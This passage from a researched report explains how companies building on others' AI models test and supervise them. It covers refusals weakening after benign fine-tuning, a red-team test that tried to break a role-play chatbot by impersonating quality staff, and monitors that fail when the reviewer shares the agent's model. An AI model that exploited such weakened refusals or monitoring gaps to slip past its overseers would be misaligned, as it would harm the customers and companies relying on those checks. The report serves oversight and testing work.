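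The newest measurements come from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most versions used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. Three datasets contained general instructions or coding requests with answers, one contained school mathematics problems, and one medical exam questions. They then sent every version 288 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether it complied. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA versions.

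Results for four of the models show how much the type of data mattered. The ranges cover all the LoRA runs of each type.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | After general instructions or coding | After mathematics or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
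| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Of the 138 versions, 84 answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original model had. When the researchers retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B instead of using LoRA, its compliance rate rose to between 53.5% and 84.4%. An integrator cannot reliably predict the result from the type of training data. Training on the mathematics problems left most models' refusals intact but raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Repeating a run with a different random starting point changed the compliance rate by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26.

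Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's internal numbers to classify a request as harmful or harmless. At the end of the user's request, the probe was at least 97.7% accurate in every version, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last point before the model starts its answer, the same method missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Fine-tuning apparently left the distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact but weakened its connection to refusing.

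A company that hosts its own model might be able to use that finding by fitting a probe before fine-tuning and using it as an alarm afterwards, although the probe was less reliable on requests from sources the researchers had not used to fit it. A company that rents its model cannot build such a probe, but it can send a few hundred harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the refusal rates, which requires no access to the weights.

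It is less clear how far such a comparison can be relied on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same set of mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose refusals survived in Cao's experiments. The paper proposes a method for preventing the damage, which gave the researchers some interest in showing a large problem, but differences in set-up could also explain the conflict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly large differences in safety scores. An integrator should therefore test the exact version it will release, and run the test more than once.

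Safety tests also disagree about medical models, which integrators sell to hospitals. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical's rate of unsafe answers was 59.6 percentage points higher than that of the model it was built from, while the rate for another medical model, Aloe-Beta, was 35.8 points lower than its base model's. Aloe-Beta's makers had included safety examples in its training data, but its base version of Llama had an unsafe rate of 59.7%, which left a lot of room for improvement. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the reverse for models from the same two families, with UltraMedical becoming safer and Aloe less safe. A hospital that saw only one of these studies could easily choose the wrong supplier.

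*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, offers a more controlled comparison. It compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Both medical versions scored lower, the smaller at 4.50 against 5.60 and the larger at 4.85 against 6.40. Evidence on bias is weaker. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's background, against 6 of 40 for the original. With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance.

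The simplest remedy researchers have proposed is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. The invented company could add a few hundred harmful requests, each with a suitable refusal, to the past support questions it uses to fine-tune its hosted model. It could then check that the model has not started to refuse ordinary customers.

### How much testing developers do

Few researchers have asked developers who build on other companies' models how they test them. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 such developers for about an hour each. They then surveyed 86 more through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and classified 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures.

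Of the 16 developers interviewed, 14 described testing or evaluating the safety of a model. Their thoroughness varied widely. One developer picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe, while others combined automatic scores with human review of real data. Only five mentioned reading up on the base model's risks before testing, and only three had looked at what was in the datasets. Eight said they relied on their model suppliers to have followed good safety practice.

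In the survey, 84% of respondents said that they tested model behaviour regularly or as a priority, but only 73% said the same of testing for misuse. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey. Respondents rated a shortage of staff and poor documentation of models and datasets highest as obstacles, and 85% agreed that suitable benchmarks were lacking. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

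Gao and colleagues compared these concerns with the recorded incidents. Unreliable models were involved in 50.3% of the incidents, harmful or biased output in 32.4%, and irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%, with some incidents counted in more than one category. Developers had rated irresponsible use the least important of eight concerns, which the researchers took as a sign that it gets too little attention. But the difference in ratings was small, with irresponsible use at 4.21 out of 5 and the top concern at 4.56.

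The sample limits what the study can show about integrators. The researchers contacted 667 people on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get 13 interviews, and those who accepted may care more about safety than those who did not. About 40% of the survey respondents had two years' experience or less in software engineering. All participants described their own practices, and no one checked their answers. The incident database is biased in a different way because it relies on public reports. It contains few data leaks, perhaps because victims often don't learn of them.

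Companies that buy AI report less testing against attacks. HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* describes a June 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises, done in partnership with QualiZeal, which sells software testing. 26% said their organisations did ad hoc adversarial testing, and 14% said their organisations used an external audit or assessment. The most common method was manual review of samples, at 73%. Accuracy was measured by 88%, and bias and fairness by 47%.

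The 26% figure probably understates how many organisations test against attacks. The answer option described adversarial testing as "ad hoc and not systematic", so a company with a thorough programme may not have chosen it. Elsewhere in the survey, 46% said they measured safety and adversarial robustness. Only 57% had generative AI in production, so some of the others may have had little to test yet. The sponsor also benefits if companies conclude they need more testing. Even if the sample were random, a result of 14% among 101 people would be consistent with a true figure of about 8% to 22% of all such organisations.

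### Singapore's pilots with outside testers

Singapore has run the most detailed public experiment in testing finished products. In February 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The organisations included Changi Airport, Changi General Hospital, the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, and the drug company MSD. The testers ranged from the accounting firm PwC to start-ups such as Advai and Resaro.

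The pilot's rules required an outside party to test the application, not just the model inside it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, some only by selected users, and 12 served an organisation's own staff. The AI Verify Foundation listed inaccurate output as a risk for 15 applications, harmful content for nine, unfair bias for five and security for three. Standard benchmarks were little help with most of these, because public datasets don't contain the answers to questions about, for example, a bank's internal rules. Testers more often wrote questions for each application, generated unusual cases or attacked the product.

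Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had plenty of old patient records, but someone had to mark the correct answers in them before they could be used for automated grading. In five cases, confidentiality rules kept testers from seeing the data, the instructions or even the application. Four testing teams could not see the steps inside the product, and four struggled to get enough of the experts' time. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

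A later test of a voice chatbot shows why repeat tests need to be broad. Nanyang Technological University's medical school uses the chatbot to play patients so that students can practise asking questions. According to the case study *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, the testing firm Knovel Engineering asked the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, in both English and Chinese. It also tried to break the role-play by announcing that the simulation was over or by claiming to be from the quality assurance team. After the first round, the school fixed the weaknesses Knovel had found, and the chatbot resisted such attacks better. But the updated version had become unstable in how it handled the two languages, which Knovel would have missed if it had repeated only the attacks. The testing took 30 days, and much of it was manual.

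That test was part of the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which succeeded the pilot in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026), and Singapore had announced a programme to accredit testing firms. After the pilot, participants had asked for accreditation and for common standards under which two testers would reach the same verdict on the same product. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval said testing was too costly and complex for companies without deep expertise or large security budgets.

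Neither programme shows how safe the applications were. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for participants, says that results will stay confidential between the tester and the company, and offers no certification. Confidentiality probably helped attract banks and hospitals. The participants were volunteers who already wanted outside testing, so the difficulties they reported may be milder than those a typical integrator faces.

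### What 300 tests without a failure can prove

The pilot's small test sets raise a statistical question that also applies to the invented company. Its assistant for the bank handles 20,000 conversations a day. Before release, the company runs 300 independent test conversations and finds no serious failure.

If the assistant fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that chance is 4.9%. A clean run would be unlikely if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. By the rule of three, the upper bound after n independent tests without a failure is about 3/n.

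At 20,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 200 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out 200. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need about 60,000 tests without a failure.

Even companies that sell testing services can get this arithmetic wrong. In a guest column in the pilot's main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 times. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is about 63%.

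The rule of three also rests on assumptions that live use tends to break:

- The tests must be independent. If the company wrote ten questions and reworded each 30 times, it may in effect have run only ten tests, and ten clean tests leave room for a failure rate of 26%.
- The tests must resemble real conversations. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers write in Spanish and 15 of the 300 tests did too. For Spanish alone the upper bound is 18%, or about 180 failures among 1,000 conversations a day.
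- The grader must recognise every failure. If it misses one in five, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 250 failures a day.
- The assistant must stay the same. A new model version, an edited instruction or an outdated document in the search folder can change the failure rate.

Attackers violate the assumptions of random testing more than ordinary customers do. A fraudster keeps trying questions until one works, then reuses it and perhaps shares it. A failure that random testing would find once in a million conversations can then happen every few minutes. The company should report its results on hostile input separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

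Reading real conversations can make up for some of these weaknesses. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the first week and find no serious failure, the bound falls to about 0.3%, or 60 failures a day, and the sample comes from the bank's actual customers. But any failure they find has already happened to someone. How many failures the bank can tolerate depends on how serious they are. It could tolerate 200 wrong answers about opening hours, but not 200 disclosures of other people's balances.

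### Whether narrow systems need less testing

The hypothetical company has 40 narrow systems and might reasonably object that it cannot give each one this much attention. Less can go wrong with software that only assigns a message to one of twelve departments. It can output only a department's name, so it cannot insult a customer or explain how to make a weapon, and weakened refusals hardly matter. A sender who hides instructions in an email can at worst get that email sent to the wrong department.

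This argument justifies running fewer kinds of test, but not using fewer test cases. Suppose the message sorter gets 97% of 2,000 test messages right, and only 20 of those messages (1%) report fraud. If the sorter sends half of the fraud reports to the wrong department, its overall accuracy falls by just half a percentage point, while ten customers wait for someone to block their cards. The company would need to deliberately collect several hundred fraud reports to measure the sorter's error rate on them properly.

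Systems that score loans or screen job applicants need more kinds of test than the message sorter, because each rejected applicant sees only one decision, which makes unfair treatment of a group hard to notice. MIND Interview's screening tool needed bias tests more than many chatbots do. People may also use a narrow system for something its makers never tested. Gao and colleagues found that 15.1% of the incidents they studied involved both an unreliable model and irresponsible or unintended use.

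The company could sort its 40 systems by how much harm a wrong output would cause, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone would notice. It could skip most tests for harmful text on the message sorter, but it would need a large set of correctly labelled messages and a separate check on fraud reports. A system that suggests titles for internal documents might need only an afternoon of testing and a way for staff to report mistakes.

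## How integrators run and supervise AI agents

An agent may meet situations that nobody tested before release, so an integrator also has to supervise its agents while they work. An engineer can watch a single agent, but a company that runs many must know which agents exist, what each is allowed to access, who approves which actions, what the logs record and who can stop an agent that goes wrong.

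The main official guidance for companies that deploy agents is a framework Singapore launched on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The version revised in May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, build in technical controls and prepare users for their responsibilities. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others.

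Suppose the invented company runs a refund agent for the bank, which handles 400 complaints a day about double charges.

### Which agents exist

IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which staff create agents faster than anyone tracks them. An employee can install a coding assistant and connect it to company systems in an afternoon. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on office computers, explains that agents are hard to count because a working agent often consists of several programs: the agent itself, the small connectors that give it tools, and the browsers or command lines that those connectors drive. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Configuration files can reveal an agent that is not running, but the paper's detector does not check every place these files can be stored, so a scan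 can add to a register of agents but not replace it.

IMDA recommends that one central system issue an identity to every agent and track its permissions. Each identity should belong to a single agent and be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. For the refund agent, the company could record an owner on its staff, a contact at the bank, the model version, the tools, the spending limits and the date of the last review. If the agent logged in with an employee's account, the bank could not tell from its records which refunds the employee had made.

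Identity systems do not yet fully support this advice. IMDA acknowledges that most assume one individual with fixed permissions, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people or starts other agents. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), MCP's initial design had no authentication (a built-in way to check who was connecting), and its developers began adding it after users raised the problem.

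### What an agent may touch

IMDA's basic rule is least privilege, which means an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires and never has more authority than the person who grants it. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to limits written into the agent's instructions. For example, a payment system that rejects any refund over $50 from the agent enforces that limit even if the model misreads its instructions.

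The company and the bank might agree on these limits:

| Action | What the software allows | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Read card payments | Only those of the customer who complained | Nobody |
| Refund up to $50 | One per complaint, to the card that paid | Nobody |
| Refund between $50 and $500 | One per complaint, to the card that paid | A bank employee |
| Refund more than $500 | The agent prepares the file but cannot pay | A bank employee makes the payment |
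| Write to the customer | Standard letters, to the address on file | Nobody |
| Change an address or send money to a new account | Nothing | Not applicable |

With these limits, the agent could pay out at most $20,000 a day without approval, even if it wrongly granted all 400 complaints. If such refunds normally total about $4,000 a day, the bank could also have the payment system pause the agent at $6,000.

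The best public evidence on what agents in general can access comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study of tools that developers had published for agents. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for MCP servers, the connectors that each package one or more tools, and added those listed in Smithery, a public registry. After removing duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers, Stein kept 19,388 of 73,338 candidates. These servers contained 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

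The language model then sorted the tools by their direct effect. About 51% only let an agent read data, 13% helped it analyse or plan, and 36% let it act, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Developers downloaded the action tools disproportionately often, and these tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, though AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting figure as 24%. Much of the increase came from tools that control a whole browser or computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. Payments were still a small field, but the number of servers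 that could make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the servers, and had no record of whether an agent ever called the tools. The study also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a browser connector only to read web pages raises the share for action tools. The data exclude private tools, which would include the refund agent's link to the bank's payment system. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that act, but weak evidence about the agents that banks and hospitals run.

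The growth of browser tools also makes permissions harder to set. A refund tool has one function, so a limit on the amount covers most of what could go wrong. An agent with a browser can do nearly anything a person can do on a website, so the company cannot list its possible actions in advance. If a narrow connection to the payment system exists, the company should use it, even if a browser would be quicker to set up.

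### How far an agent should go between checks

Even at 99% reliability per step, an agent whose errors are independent completes a 20-step task only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The same calculation gives these success rates for other tasks:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

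To complete 99% of 20-step tasks, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose 1% of complaints confuse the agent so much that it gets every step wrong, and it handles the rest perfectly. Its error rate per step is 1%, and it completes 99% of tasks. If instead no task contains more than one error, the same error rate per step makes 20% of tasks fail. Since 99% reliability per step can mean any task success rate from 80% to 99%, the company has to measure whole tasks as well as steps.

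An early error can do more damage than a late one. If a refund agent opens the wrong customer's account, every later step may work as designed and still send money to the wrong person. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. It makes sense to put a check right after steps that others depend on. Ordinary software can confirm that two payments have the same shop, amount and date before the agent continues. If such checks caught and corrected four out of five errors, an error rate of 1% per step would fall to 0.2%, and the success rate over 20 independent steps would rise from 82% to 96%.

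Many companies already keep tasks short. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

### Who approves what

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent does something unusual. Users can add their own limits. The approval request should be short and state the risk clearly. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, told IMDA that its coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and explains complicated commands in everyday language before an engineer approves them. For a $120 refund, the bank's employee could see the two payments, the rule that applies and the amount, with the full record one click away. If nobody is available to approve a refund, the refund should wait.

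Requiring approval too often can make it worthless. If 60 refunds a day need approval and each takes three minutes, the bank needs three hours of an employee's time each day. Approving all 400 would take 20 hours, and staff who see hundreds of correct proposals tend to stop reading them closely. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

To detect it, IMDA suggests tracking how fast people decide and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. But a low rejection rate is ambiguous. If an employee rejects one of the 60 refunds each day, the agent may be making one mistake a day, or three, two of which the employee misses. The bank could find out by having a second person review a random sample of approved refunds without seeing the first decision.

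### Logs and shutdown

The refund agent's log should record what the agent read, which tools it called with what inputs, what they returned, who approved the payment, and which model version and limits applied, so that an investigator can reconstruct any refund. The model's written reasoning is also useful to log, but it is poor evidence because, as IMDA notes, it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The logs also contain customers' financial data, so the bank has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

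The company's duty engineer and the bank's operations manager should each be able to stop the agent without asking the other first. The surest method is to cancel the agent's identity, so that the payment system rejects its requests even if the program keeps running. Someone then has to sort out unfinished tasks, such as a refund that went through without a letter to the customer. Employees also have to take over the agent's 400 complaints a day. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the May changes, highlights a new warning that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand once agents have taken it over. A shutdown drill twice a year would show whether the bank can still manage without the agent.

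Commercial agents are not always easy to stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents of 30 leading agent products and found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the invented company ran its six agents on such a platform, stopping the bank's refunds could also cut off the hospital group.

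### What agent suppliers publish

This is the latest edition of the Index, the most detailed public comparison of agent products. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept those that could pursue broad goals with little supervision, choose their own tools and change things outside a chat window. Each product also had to be publicly available by the end of 2025, usable without programming and suited to many kinds of task. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a company that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives. The 30 products that passed were 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 business platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The refund agent would not qualify because it does one job for one customer, but the company might well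 build it on one of those platforms.

The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products. They found no information about outside testing for 23, and could document it for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four products had a system card about the agent itself, not just its base model. For business platforms, the products an integrator is most likely to build on, 66% of the safety questions were unanswered.

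These figures measure only what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the products. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A supplier may test thoroughly and share the results only with customers. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the methods nor the results. An integrator with enough buying power can ask for unpublished results before it signs a contract, but a smaller one may have to run the tests itself.

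### When many agents share one model

Nearly all the products in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Most of the exceptions come from Chinese developers that use their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a loss of safety in one model could affect many products at once, and Stein makes a similar argument about faulty updates. Both describe a possible failure that they did not measure.

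Suppose four of the invented company's six agents use its rented model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults were independent, the chance of all four failing in the same month would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the faults instead came from updates to the shared model, with a 1% chance each month of an update that breaks all four, the chance of all four failing together would be one in 100, a million times higher. The company can expect an average of 0.04 faulty agents a month in both cases, so the average would not show this difference.

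A second model's review is also less reliable when it shares the agent's base model. Suppose the refund agent gets four of its 400 complaints wrong each day, and a second model reviews its decisions. If the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, about two wrong decisions get through every five days. If it has the same base model as the agent and misses 60% because it misreads the same rules, about 12 get through in that time.

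The company can stay on one model version where its supplier allows this, and try each update on a small share of complaints before moving all four agents to it. It can also keep a substitute from another model family ready, but the substitute needs its own instructions and tests, which cost money even if the company never uses it. Staufer and colleagues note that one advantage of concentration is that outside evaluators can focus on a handful of models, though their findings would still not cover the refund agent's tools and limits.

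IMDA's May revision added advice on managing such changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on its output. It reports that PwC Singapore has assigned one internal team to watch for model changes in its report-writing agents, so that users do not have to.

### Whether companies follow Singapore's framework

The evidence that companies follow the framework comes mainly from case studies they contributed to it. The most concrete comes from Dayos, a Singapore software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of them. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve.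 It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scoring still depends on judgment. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent reset a password for the wrong person, that person could read private information before anyone reversed the reset.

Larger companies describe similar limits. The drug company MSD, with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of independence and reviews the higher levels more strictly. By default it keeps agents that come with purchased software inside that software. MSD was still building the system that would enforce its rules on the most independent agents as they ran. At the Singaporean bank OCBC, agents draft memos on where private clients' wealth came from, but employees check the figures and make every decision.

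One case study conflicts with the framework's own advice on least privilege. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its departments, and gives its internal system access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate between teams. The company put stricter limits on an agent that talks to outsiders, which is presumably why IMDA included the case study.

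The companies volunteered for these case studies and described themselves, and some may have had these rules before the framework existed. The case studies cannot show what share of companies follow the framework. Dayos, MSD and OCBC describe how they designed their controls but give no rejection rates, audit findings or counts of agents that went wrong. For better evidence about the invented company's agent, the bank can ask how many refunds the company's approvers rejected last quarter, how many errors the second reviewer found among the refunds they accepted, and how long it took to stop the agent in the last drill.

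## Whether frontier AI laws cover integrators

The bank has to ask for such figures because no frontier AI law requires the invented company to produce them. California, New York and the European Union regulate developers of powerful general-purpose models, and they decide whom to regulate mainly by how much computation went into training. The company does far too little training to be covered by any of these laws. Coverage is less certain for an integrator that fine-tunes a much larger model, because the two American laws do not make clear whether the original developer's computation counts toward the integrator's total.

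### The thresholds in the three laws

Lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its languages, intended uses and restrictions. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

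Under SB 53, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from its own internal use of its models. The law's civil penalties apply only to these large developers. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review notes.

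New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same definitions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster, another law firm, explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It also requires large frontier developers to file an ownership statement every two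 years and share the cost of the office that supervises them.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, regardless of its training compute. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give integrators the information they need to build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

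Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the documentation for integrators unless the model poses systemic risk. An integrator that builds on an exempt model may therefore have no legal right to the information that a customer of a closed model receives.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
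| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | No threshold |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

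The Commission can now also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Building a product on someone else's frontier model does not make an integrator a frontier developer. Both American laws define "deploy" broadly enough that it arguably includes selling software with a rented frontier model inside, but the duties fall on developers. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes SB 53 as unusual because it targets developers instead of the businesses that use AI tools. One provision of New York's Act is more loosely drafted. It allows the state to fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without a current ownership statement, and the Act never defines "large frontier model". Only large frontier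 developers have to file the statement, so the invented company should not need one for the model it rents.

### Estimating training compute

A company can estimate a language model's training compute, C, from two numbers that developers of open-weight models often publish:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its output. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, making the total 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

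The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large open-weight models instead divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so for these models P should be the number of parameters active for each token.

Suppose the invented company hosts a model the size of DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters, it would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

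The company then fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens. This adds 6 × 37 billion × 20 billion, or about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 0.14% of the original compute. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so dividing one token count by the other gives the same percentage. Twenty billion tokens is a lot for an integrator. A set of 5,000 support questions with answers, at 500 tokens each, comes to only 2.5 million. Training with LoRA would skip part of the backward calculation and need closer to four operations per parameter than six.

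The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. The company multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second runs at half speed, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the company could expect these costs:

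| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's fine-tuning | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 2,500 | $7,500 |
| One third of the base model's compute | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 615,000 | $1.8 million |
| The American threshold | 10²⁶ | 56 million | $170 million |

The company has annual revenue of $300 million, so it could afford a training run of the second size, but a run of the third size would cost more than half of that revenue.

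### The EU's one-third guideline

The second row matters because the AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The invented company would have to fine-tune on about 4.9 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, nearly 250 times as many as it uses.

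The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed compute threshold would cover modest changes to a large model but not extensive changes to a small one.

The one-third threshold does not appear to have changed since the European Commission first proposed it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found the same threshold in both, though the final version made clear that it applies only to downstream companies. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave one third in April 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

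The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third now, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models. Anysphere and Cognition, which train models further and sell them under their own names, are more likely to reach that threshold than a company that trains a model to answer support questions.

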